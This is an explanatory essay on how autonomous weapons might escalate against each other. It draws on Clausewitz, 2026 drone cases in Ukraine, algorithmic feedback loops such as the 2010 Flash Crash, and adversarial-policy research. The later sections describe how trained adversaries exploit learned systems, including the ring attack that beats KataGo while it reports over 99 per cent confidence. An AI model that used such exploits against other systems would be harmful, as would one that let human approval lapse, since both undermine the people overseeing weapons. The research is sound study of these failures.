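# Friction, chance and miscalculation when autonomous weapons fight each other

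## What friction and chance mean, and where autonomous weapons now fight

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have relied on partly automatic defences for decades, and reports from Ukraine in 2026 described drones that had killed people while out of contact with any operator. As both sides in a war acquire such weapons, their machines will meet more often, and a fight between them can go in ways that neither commander intended. The vocabulary for this problem comes from *On War*, an unfinished book by the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz that his widow published in 1832.

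### Friction, fog and chance

Friction is Clausewitz's word for the many small difficulties that make action in war fall short of the plan. "Everything is very simple in War," he wrote, "but the simplest thing is difficult." He gives the example of a traveller who sets out towards evening on the last two stages of a day's journey, four or five leagues on the high road, expecting fresh horses at each station. At the second-to-last station he finds no horses, or very bad ones. The country turns hilly, the road is poor, night falls, and he is glad to reach the next station and a miserable bed. None of these obstacles alone would have upset his plan, and he could hardly have listed them before he left.

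Clausewitz argued that an army looks like a simple machine, but every battalion is made up of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause a delay. Friction therefore occurs throughout an army, rather than at a few points as in mechanics, so chance can affect any part of it. His example was the weather. Fog can keep a battery from firing at the right moment or a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

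The related phrase "fog of war" now means uncertainty about where forces are, what they are doing and what they intend. Clausewitz thought that three-quarters of the things on which action in war depends are hidden in "clouds of great uncertainty" (later translators chose "fog"). A commander knows his own position but learns of his opponent's only through reports, and Clausewitz held that most reports are false. He counted the difficulty of seeing things correctly among the greatest sources of friction. A miscalculation is a decision based on a wrong estimate of the opponent's actions, strength or intentions, and a commander can make one even when every part of his own army is in perfect order.

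The study *‘Shadows of Uncertainty’* (2010) interprets Clausewitz as saying that chance creates opportunities as well as wrecking plans. This fits his remark that war is the human activity most like a gambling game.

In *On War*, Clausewitz asked why wars pause at all, when any delay that helps one side should hurt the other. Part of his answer was that a commander who cannot see his opponent clearly tends to overestimate him, and so waits. Slower action also makes it easier for a commander to repair an error. Without pauses, he reasoned, each act would follow more closely on the last and everything would move towards the extreme. In his day, poor information slowed armies down. Two systems that respond to each other within a fraction of a second have no such delay unless somebody builds one in, which is the worry behind the phrase "flash war".

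### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

A conflict escalates when it grows more violent or spreads. It can do so in three ways, which differ in what somebody intended.

In deliberate escalation, the familiar kind, a government knowingly crosses a line because it expects to gain. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British economy, despite the risk of bringing neutral states into the war against it.

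Inadvertent escalation occurs when a deliberate act crosses a threshold that the actor did not know mattered. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target because the missiles suited the task. Serb leaders, who had not faced cruise missiles before in that war, saw their use as a major escalation.

Accidental escalation starts from an act nobody ordered or intended. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities for months.

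The remedies differ. A threat may deter a government from a step it is weighing, but it does not help a government that fails to grasp what its step means, which needs information, or a lost bomber crew, which needs better navigation. There is also reason not to exaggerate the accidental kind, since wars that break out without any policymaker's authorisation are rare in history, as CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, points out. Even in 1940, the stray bombs only began the chain, and leaders on both sides chose each later step.

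Autonomous weapons make it harder to distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. Suppose a commander orders drones to destroy fuel tanks in a given area, and one of them destroys a tank that the enemy regards as off limits. The commander intended attacks on fuel tanks, so in that sense the escalation is inadvertent. But no person intended an attack on that particular tank or knew it was there. If the drone had instead mistaken a water tank for a fuel tank, the escalation would clearly be accidental. The enemy may be unable to tell which of these happened, or whether the strike was deliberate.

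### One engagement, step by step

Engineers and officers usually break an engagement into a cycle of five steps: sense, classify, decide, act and assess. A gun turret that guards a city against attack drones illustrates the cycle.

Radar, cameras or microphones first pick up a moving object. Software then compares the signal with patterns it learned in training and gives each possible label a score, say 0.93 for "attack drone" and 0.05 for "bird". Next, the system checks whether the "attack drone" score is above a threshold, whether the object is inside the defended zone, and whether it is more urgent than other approaching objects. If all three are true, the turret aims and fires. The system then checks whether the object is still flying and uses the result in the next round of sensing.

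Errors in one step of this cycle carry into the next. The rules in the third step use only the label and the score. A system that labels a light aircraft "attack drone" with a score of 0.93 can follow every rule and still shoot down the aircraft. If the turret wrongly registers a miss in the last step, it fires again.

People can control the weapon at several points. Before the cycle starts, somebody sets the zone, the hours of operation, the kinds of target and the threshold. Designs differ in what people can do after that. With a "human in the loop", the system waits between deciding and acting until an operator approves the target. With a "human on the loop", the system acts unless an operator stops it, and is called a human-supervised weapon. If nobody can approve or stop the action, human control is limited to what people set before launch.

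Both kinds of control weaken as the pace rises. Hughes, a US Air Force pilot who researched AI and defence policy, expected in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (2020) that approval would become a foregone conclusion under a mass attack or a very fast one. A supervisor who only watches is prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automatic system too much and step in too late. Faster Russian drones can already cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). An operator who needs three seconds to look at a screen and press a button would use half of that time.

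In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bareis and Bächle quote the US Defense Department's 2023 definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Select" covers a wide range of cases. An operator may choose one vehicle on a screen and leave the drone to follow it, choose a petrol station and leave the drone to find something there to hit, or specify an area of several square kilometres and a list of target types. Reports about "AI drones" often fail to distinguish these cases, so it helps to ask what the operators decided in each one and what they left to the drone.

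### What is in use in late 2026

The oldest systems are defensive. According to the NSCAI, a commission that advised the US government on artificial intelligence, American weapons had had autonomous functions for more than eight decades. Autonomy has gone furthest in defending ships and bases. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* explains that a crew has only seconds to detect, evaluate and answer an incoming missile. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can search, track and fire by itself once its crew has switched it to automatic. This autonomy is narrow, because such guns guard a small volume of space around one ship or base against objects that fly fast and straight at it, while a crew stands by to switch them off.

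Drones now fight other drones in large numbers in the air war over Ukraine. Russia sends Shaheds, long-range drones of Iranian design that explode on impact, and Ukraine sends small interceptor drones to ram them or blow up beside them. In June 2026 Ukrainian media reported on a system from Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme, that automates 95 per cent of an interception. It had passed its first combat trials over the Kharkiv region, according to Богапов (2026), in *ШI-перехоплення*. The operator still picks the target and the drone does the rest, as KP.UA's *Українські дрони почали самостійно збивати "шахеди"* (2026) explains. In August РБК-Україна's *Штучний інтелект допомагає знищувати "Шахеди"* (2026) described other drones that only help an operator lock on to an air target and hold it.

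Guns are becoming more automated too. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports that more than a dozen anti-aircraft turrets driven by AI and computer vision stand near Kyiv. *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) reports a Ukrainian brigade's claim that its ground robot shot down a jet-powered Shahed on 23 November. A third of the jet-powered Shaheds got past the defences in October, so there is clear pressure to automate further. But a person may still give the order to fire an AI-driven turret or a ground robot, and soldiers steer many ground robots by remote control. The contest is also lopsided, because a basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew entered before launch. It does not choose a response to the interceptor behind it, so no exchange can build up between the two.

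The first of the two lethal cases happened in 2024 but became public only on 10 June 2026, through New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays the details. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut in what their maker calls "Terminator Mode", with instructions to destroy whatever they found. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

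The account rests on one man, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who has an interest in the matter. He wants to change Ukraine's rules, which prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors in which a person acts only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The article prefaced its own verdict on the test with "If true". If his description of the test is right, nobody could have approved or stopped an attack after launch, which is enough autonomy to meet the definition. But without video, nobody can say what the software recognised or what else it might have attacked, and the deaths were inferred from the later flights.

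The second case has better physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, aged 19, 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) sets out the findings of Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, which the New York Times published. The drones carried cameras but no antenna for contact with an operator. The one that killed the civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. One minicomputer was unencrypted, and experts found that it held terrain images for navigation and code that showed what kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise.

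The case for autonomy rests on the recognition code. The missing antenna alone would prove little, because a drone that flies blindly to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The investigators believe operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station and left it to find a target there, such as a propane tank. That would be a moderate degree of autonomy, less than in the Bakhmut test, where the operators fixed only an area. All of the evidence comes from one party to the war, and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from two other drones, but this is still much stronger evidence than one manufacturer's word.

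Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, calls the strike the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. Yet the software does not seem to have selected those three people, or anyone else, as targets. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and blew up beside it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, identifies the legal difficulty, which is that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The failure fits Clausewitz's idea of friction, because a building stood in the way, people were sheltering nearby, and the plan allowed for neither.

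More such cases are likely. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine is running its own tests in occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths, according to Meduza. Until now both armies have used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stretch of a flight, after an operator has chosen the target. Bareis and Bächle's description of fully autonomous weapons as largely a conceptual possibility was fair when they wrote it, but the events of 2026 have made it out of date.

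### No known clash between autonomous forces

None of this amounts to two autonomous forces escalating a conflict against each other, and no public record appears to show that happening anywhere. A paper in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, criticises earlier studies of autonomy and escalation for arguing mostly from concepts and offering few real cases. The paper's own cases involve uncrewed machines on one side and human decisions on both. In February 2018, for example, an armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel then struck Syrian air defences. The exchange ended when Russia intervened. The escalation was fast and dangerous and began with an uncrewed aircraft, but people ordered the responses.

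Autonomous weapons may have fought each other without any public record of it. States classify most of their work on these weapons, as Bareis and Bächle note, and a clash that lasted four seconds might leave no trace outside the two sides' military logs. No case is publicly known, so claims about how such a clash would go have to rest on other kinds of evidence.

Past accidents show how people and automatic systems go wrong together. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the highly automated Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft (an error known as fratricide). Investigators have documented both cases at length, but neither involved a machine opponent.

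Financial markets do have machines on every side. Trading programs from rival firms react to one another in fractions of a second, and exchanges keep time-stamped records of every order. But the programs risk only money, and they all trade under the rules of an exchange that can halt trading. Games let researchers test a learning system against unfamiliar opponents thousands of times, but in conditions far more orderly than a battlefield. Simulated crises include governments, threats and nuclear weapons, but the players are AI models or volunteers who face no real consequences.

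Partly automated combat, as in Ukraine, is the closest existing parallel to autonomous weapons fighting each other. It has real stakes, bad weather and an enemy who adapts from week to week. But a person is still involved in most engagements, and accounts of the fighting usually come from people who are fighting the war or selling the weapons.

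## Feedback between machines that each follow their rules

In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics book by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54. By 18 April the more expensive new copy was priced at $23,698,655.93. Both sellers used software to set their prices, as the biologist Michael Eisen explained in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), and neither program had a fault.

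*Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011) names the sellers as profnath and bordeebook. Both used very simple rules. Profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, presumably to stay slightly cheaper, while bordeebook's program charged 1.270589 times profnath's price. Bordeebook may have charged more because it did not own a copy of the book. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) reports Eisen's guess that bordeebook relied on its good reputation to attract a buyer, and would then have bought profnath's copy and kept the 27 per cent difference.

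Each program updated its price once a day, so a full round multiplied the price by 1.270589 × 0.9983, or about 1.268, a rise of nearly 27 per cent a day. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, the two copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95 when Eisen first looked. Ten rounds multiply the higher price by 10.8, which gives $23.7 million. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) reports that Eisen watched from 8 to 18 April, which fits ten daily rounds. A price starting at $35.54 would have reached the same level in about eight weeks. Profnath eventually noticed and cut its price, and bordeebook's program followed it down to 1.27 times the new figure.

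Neither rule produces this growth alone. If the other seller had always charged $40, bordeebook's program would have listed the book at $50.82 and stayed there. Prices grew because the two factors multiplied to more than 1, and neither seller knew the other's factor. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input, and such a cycle can amplify or dampen what the system does. If bordeebook had used a factor of 1.001, the product would have been just under 1 and both prices would have drifted slowly towards zero.

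### A toy model of an armed exchange

The same arithmetic applies to two forces whose machines answer attacks automatically. Suppose side B attacks with a force *F*, such as a number of drones or missiles. Side A's system answers every attack with *a* times the force it faces, and side B's system answers with *b* times. A's first reply has force *aF*, and B's next attack has force *abF*. The product *ab* is the feedback gain, the factor by which the force changes over one exchange. After *n* exchanges the force is *F*(*ab*)ⁿ, which grows if *ab* is above 1 and dies down if *ab* is below 1.

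If both sides are slightly restrained, with a = b = 0.95, the gain is 0.9025, so an attack of 100 units leads to a reply of 95, a counter-reply of about 90, and so on down. If both systems overestimate every attack by 10 per cent, each still answers with 0.95 times the attack it perceives, but that is 1.045 times the real attack. The gain becomes 1.045 × 1.045, or about 1.09, and the force doubles in about eight exchanges. This happens without any change to the rules of engagement, and each side's logs would record replies smaller than the attacks it believed it faced.

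| Full exchanges | Both estimates correct (gain 0.90) | One side overestimates by 10% (gain 0.99) | Both overestimate by 10% (gain 1.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 60 | 96 | 155 |
| 10 | 36 | 93 | 241 |
| 20 | 13 | 86 | 582 |

When only one side overestimates, the exchange still dies down, though very slowly. Errors that fall evenly above and below the truth also do less harm, because they do not change the average gain. The danger comes from a bias that both systems share, such as recognition software that tends to count debris as drones. Overestimates made Clausewitz's commanders wait, but in the model they directly increase the size of the next reply.

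The exchange that dies down, in the first case, still does harm. The combined total of both sides' attacks approaches 2,000 units, twenty times the attack that started it.

This toy model puts all force on one scale, keeps a and b fixed, and gives neither side any purpose beyond replying. The general approach has a respectable history, though. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson used related equations to study arms races, in which each state's military spending rises with its rival's and falls under the weight of its own cost. Such a race runs away unless the restraints outweigh the reactions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also lists chaos and indefinitely repeating cycles among the patterns that interacting systems can produce, and a model with a single fixed gain can show neither.

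Real rules of engagement probably also contain thresholds. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an imagined scenario in which states write "red lines" into the software of their drone fleets, and each automatic response crosses the other side's next line until a world war results. That ending would require a great many lines in unlucky places. Still, with thresholds, unlike in the simple model, the gain can be well below 1 in a small skirmish and jump above 1 once a line is crossed, so calm behaviour in a hundred minor incidents would be weak evidence about the next one.

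The gain also doesn't show how quickly the exchanges happen. Eight exchanges at one a day take more than a week, which gives governments time to talk, but at four seconds each they take about half a minute. Feedback has caused financial crashes, wars and ecological disasters at many speeds, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* identifies speed as what distinguishes a flash crash from the rest.

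### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes and soon regained most of it. Staff of two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. Their joint findings are dated 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). The CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, summarised them a few days later in *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference* (2010).

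Traders were already nervous about European debt. The investigators concentrated on the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. By 2.30 p.m. the outstanding buy orders for it had shrunk to 45 per cent of their level earlier in the day. A large trader then used a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at up to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

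High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, took some of these contracts and tried to pass them on within seconds. Much of the day's trading consisted of such firms passing contracts back and forth, which the CFTC's economists called "hot potato volume". All of it counted towards the volume that determined how fast the selling program sold. For example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program could sell 900 in the next. If the firms passed contracts around until the count reached 20,000, it could sell 1,800, even though no additional buyer wanted to keep them. The program was built to sell more when volume rose, as if higher volume meant that the market could absorb more, and its own sales helped to raise the volume.

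In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts, and the market fell another 6.4 per cent. Other sellers who were not just trading within the day sold a net 45,000. Buyers who were not just trading within the day took only about 50,000 of these 80,000 contracts, and the remaining 30,000 sold slowly and at much lower prices.

Just after 2.45 p.m., when buy orders had fallen to 1 per cent of their earlier level, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. New buy orders came in during the pause, and prices then began to recover. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. CME Group had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but Gensler also called the pause a critical moment. The pause stopped the crash without anyone having to understand it, and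 the official explanation took almost five months.

Economists and prosecutors have disputed parts of that explanation. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of individual transactions to compare 6 May with the previous three days, and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. In an earlier version of the study, they concluded that these firms had not triggered the crash, but that their response to the selling had made prices more volatile. In April 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market. A CFTC official said he was at least significantly responsible for the order imbalance that day, which was one of the conditions for the crash.

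Machines only partly caused the crash. A person chose the selling program's reckless settings, other sellers sold more than it did, and someone may have been deceiving the algorithms. The finding by Kirilenko and colleagues still matters most for weapons. Anyone watching the high-frequency programs for malfunctions would have seen them behaving as they had all week.

### Other collisions between algorithms

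Chiodo and Müller call such events algorithmic collisions, and their simplest example is a dinner party. The host thought it rude to leave a guest's plate empty, and the guest thought it rude to leave food on a plate. The host kept serving and the guest kept eating until one of the two researchers, who was also at the table, explained each custom to the other person. Two self-driving cars from different makers could have a similar problem if one avoids a collision by veering left and the other by veering right.

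Machines can interfere with each other even when none of them responds to the others. Suppose several electricity companies control their customers' car chargers, and each calculates that demand will be lowest at 2 a.m. All the chargers then switch on at once, and the grid may fail.

Chiodo and Müller also include the case of Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012, a technician forgot to copy new code to a server. The system no longer registered completed orders as complete, so it kept placing them, and the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. This loop ran inside a single company and involved no opponent's machine.

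The number of possible collisions grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so testing every pair soon becomes impractical even when all the owners cooperate. Chiodo and Müller describe their work as an early concept paper, and it gives no estimate of how often harmful collisions occur. They treat military escalation as the better-studied case and point out that the parties are at least known and identifiable states. Knowing which state is involved helps a government work out whom to contact, but it doesn't help an engineer learn what rule the other side's weapon follows.

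### The "flash war" argument

In April 2015 Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* cited the Amazon case alongside the Flash Crash and warned that autonomous weapons could start a "flash war". Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, developed the comparison in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) and returned to it in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018).

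He argues that because faster reactions win fights, competition gives armed forces a reason to remove human approval wherever it slows them down, even if they would prefer to keep it. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors adopt machines whose decisions are bad but faster. Once both sides have removed human approval, their systems will meet without having trained or tested together, since no army gives its software to an enemy. Some of these encounters will go in ways that neither side foresaw. With no arbiter to call "time out", the machines can do a great deal of damage before a supervisor understands what is happening.

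Scharre's argument implies a dilemma for designers. A weapon whose behaviour the enemy can predict is less likely to cause a surprise, but the enemy can exploit its predictability, as the London trader allegedly did with the trading programs. Hiding or varying the weapon's behaviour to prevent this makes a collision more likely.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said he expected machine combat on the scale of a large flash war to be several decades away. Automated air and missile defences have a long record, but he noted that they have seen little wartime use in their automatic modes, which makes that record less reassuring.

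### Where the comparison with markets holds

Scharre rightly stresses that war, unlike a market, has no referee. The Chicago exchange stopped every E-Mini trader at the same moment, so no firm lost anything by stopping. In war each side has to stop itself. *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* describes a case in which country A breaks into country B's networks to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and attack A's computers, A's defences strike back, and the conflict escalates. If B's staff notice and switch their system off, A's system can keep attacking. Both sides would be better off if both stopped, but whichever stops first is exposed to attack. Countries could conceivably arrange mutual pauses for their weapons, but they would have to negotiate them beforehand.

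Secrecy makes the problem worse. Opposing armies hide their algorithms, as traders do, but they lack the shared order book, rules and public price that traders have. In the toy model, every reply depends on an estimate of the last attack, and an estimate of how many drones are approaching through smoke is much less reliable than a price on a screen. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that outsiders can see and count drones, but would have to inspect software to check an agreed limit on autonomy, and adversaries have good reason to refuse inspection.

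Exchanges can also cancel or reprice some trades that were clearly errors, and after the Flash Crash CME Group asked for uniform standards for doing so. A drone crew has no similar way to reverse a strike on a fuel depot.

Unlike prices, weapons have physical limits. Raising a price costs the seller nothing, which is why a book could reach $23.7 million, but force runs out. If each side in the toy model has a stock of 1,000 units and overestimates by 10 per cent, Side B, whose first attack uses 100 units, spends about 926 in its first seven attacks. Its eighth should use 185, but only 74 are left, so the exchange collapses just before the force of B's attacks would have doubled. Scharre makes the same point about a single malfunctioning weapon, which can go on attacking the wrong targets only until its magazine is empty.

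Finite ammunition limits how much damage a runaway exchange can do, but it is a poor safety device because most of the damage has happened by the time the ammunition runs out. With correct estimates, side B would eventually use up nearly the same stock, but it would take 23 attacks to use what it otherwise uses in seven. The main benefit of the lower gain is that people have more time to intervene.

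Distance also slows the exchange. A drone that cruises at 200 kilometres an hour needs 15 minutes to cover 50 kilometres. If each side launches only when the other's drones arrive, one full exchange takes half an hour and eight take four hours. Reloading the launchers takes time as well. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* argues that a flash war could erupt even faster than the crash of 2010, since a battlefield is less predictable than a regulated market. This seems wrong for long-range drones and missiles, which need time to reach their targets even if the software decides in milliseconds. The claim is more plausible for two groups of armed drones already in the air over the same field.

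A further objection is that a feedback loop needs systems on both sides that may strike back without human approval, such as a battery that fires automatically at the launch site of whatever attacks it. A gun that only shoots at incoming drones does not fire at the place they came from. In the model its a is zero, and so is the gain, however fast it fires and however badly it counts. The interceptors that Ukraine uses against Shaheds are of this kind. An army can automate its defences thoroughly without permitting any of them to strike back, so a flash war is less inevitable than a simple race for speed suggests. Defence is harder to separate from attack when the two sides' machines are close together, since a drone that defends its own group by destroying an enemy drone has also made an attack.

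The market comparison fits best in cyberspace, where ammunition, distance and reloading hardly matter and replies can follow within milliseconds. In *Army of None*, Scharre warns that automated "hacking back", a counterattack on the computers an attack comes from, could cause a "flash cyberwar". Attackers often work through computers hijacked from uninvolved owners, so an automatic counterattack could also draw third parties' systems into the exchange. But Scharre found no publicly known example of automated hacking back.

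Feedback loops can also form when people take part in the decisions, though these loops are slower. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which the United States and China fight a limited nuclear "flash war" in 2024, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons and leaders authorise the nuclear strikes. A story is not evidence that this would happen, but the mechanism is easy to follow. *Preventing a flash war* gives the example of an AI system that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, on the border between Poland and Lithuania, and proposes several responses. The commander has minutes to choose and no time to check the warning. If the system has overestimated the attack by 10 per cent, the commander's approved response will be too large by about the same amount.

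## Learning systems facing opponents they never trained against

In the toy model, each side's machine responds to an attack with a fixed multiple of the force it faces. A learning system's response is harder to describe with one number. Its engineers know how it responds to the opponents it faced in training, but they may not know how it will respond to the different ones it will face in a war.

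Since no army can practise against the enemy's real software, developers usually train programs by self-play instead. A program plays copies of itself millions of times, and the training process makes the moves that led to wins more likely. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, and nobody has to write it by hand. *DiffFP* (2025) describes self-play as still a dominant method because it scales well and has succeeded in many complex domains.

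When a program trains against copies of itself, the copies share its tendencies. If none of them tries a certain tactic, the program gets no practice against it, and its response depends on the rest of its training. An opponent who uses that tactic causes a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a model's training and those in use. Bad weather can cause one too, but an opponent can deliberately seek the conditions that a particular weapon handles worst.

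### How a high average can hide a weakness

Suppose there are three styles of flying a fighter drone, A, B and C. The table gives the chance that the style in each row beats the style in each column.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| **B** | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| **C** | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Suppose that, among three styles of air combat, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Such a game is non-transitive, so nobody can rank the styles from best to worst. Engineers test A against a hundred simulated opponents, of which 95 fly style B and five fly style C. If A beats B in nine fights out of ten and loses to C just as often, it wins 86 per cent of its fights and looks excellent, but an enemy who always flies style C will beat it nine times out of ten.

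A drone that picked one of the three styles at random before each fight would win half its fights against any opponent, so no enemy could exploit it. In theory, an idealised form of self-play arrives at a safe mixture like this. Practical training often produces a different strategy, and researchers have spent several years measuring how far it is from the safe mixture.

### An opponent that wins by falling over

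In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used simulated humanoid robots. In one of the games, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned through hundreds of millions of steps of self-play. The researchers stopped it from learning further and trained a new blocker only to beat it, using less than 3 per cent as many steps.

The new blocker stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. This "adversarial policy", a strategy that makes one particular opponent play badly, won 86 per cent of the games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker.

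To find out why, the researchers gave the runner a fixed, false reading of its opponent's position, which in effect blinded it. The blinded runner lost 78 per cent of its games against a normal blocker but won 99 per cent against the collapsed one, which showed that seeing the strange posture had caused the falls.

Unfamiliar behaviour alone was seldom enough to defeat the victim. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of these games, though the same crude opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of simulated penalty shootouts. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses at once, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One wrestler fell over in 88 per cent of its attempts to tackle the kneeling adversary, but two others did better against it than against normal opponents. A weapon therefore won't necessarily fail the first time it meets an unfamiliar enemy,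 since the reliable failures came from opponents that had trained against the victim.

Retraining the runner cut the adversarial blocker's wins from 87 to about 10 per cent. The researchers then repeated the search against the retrained runner and found another blocker, which lay flat, tripped the runner and won at least as often as the first.

### The Go program that thought it was winning

These robots moved worse than people do, and that weakness alone might explain why they were easy to fool. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go and far better than any human player.

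Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule that forbade such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. By ordinary statistics, that result put KataGo's true rate of defeat by this adversary below about 0.3 per cent. The estimate did not carry over to a second adversary, which the researchers trained against the patched program and which won all 1,048 of its games.

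In those games KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. When the original version searched enough to be clearly superhuman, it lost 97 per cent of its games to the second adversary. Even with 10 million search steps per move, which would take more than an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

The second adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It otherwise played so poorly that amateurs could beat it, even though KataGo beat professionals. This surprised researchers who had expected that, as Go players improved, whoever beat a strong player would more reliably beat weaker ones too. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the flaw.

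For most of a typical losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. Often the estimate collapsed only one move before its opponent captured the ring of stones. A commander who relied on such an estimate would miscalculate badly, and a rule to call a human when confidence drops would trigger too late.

The adversary could consult a copy of KataGo's neural network as often as it liked. An enemy army normally lacks that advantage, though it might get a copy of its opponent's network from a captured drone like the unencrypted one from Zaporizhzhia. The adversary won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of its games against two other strong Go programs, on which it had not practised. But a Go expert on the team learned the trick by studying its games, and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. Other people have since used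 the trick against several programs.

### Attempts to repair the flaw

The same research group tested three defences against this weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to the program's training games, which stopped the original attack. But a new adversary won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version with a different method, which got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Another adversary, which built a bigger and more oblong ring, won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version even when KataGo used a very high level of search.

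Next, the researchers ran an arms race in which attacker and defender took turns to improve for nine rounds. The final defender beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, then won 81 per cent of its games at a moderate level of search. When the defender searched eight times as much, that attacker won only 4 per cent, so the training had bought some real protection. (The attacker from the ninth round still won 42 per cent at a much higher level.)

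For the last defence, the researchers built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the old kind was causing the weakness. The new program lost 78 per cent of its games to a ring attack. They took this to rule out the type of network as the cause, and considered self-play a likely one.

### What experiments in 2025 and 2026 add

Some researchers still recommend self-play as preparation for unfamiliar opponents. *ARAC* (2025) states that it helps a system generalise to opponents it has not seen, and cites a rising success rate against the system's own starting version. This is weak evidence, because an earlier version of the system is about the most familiar opponent it could face.

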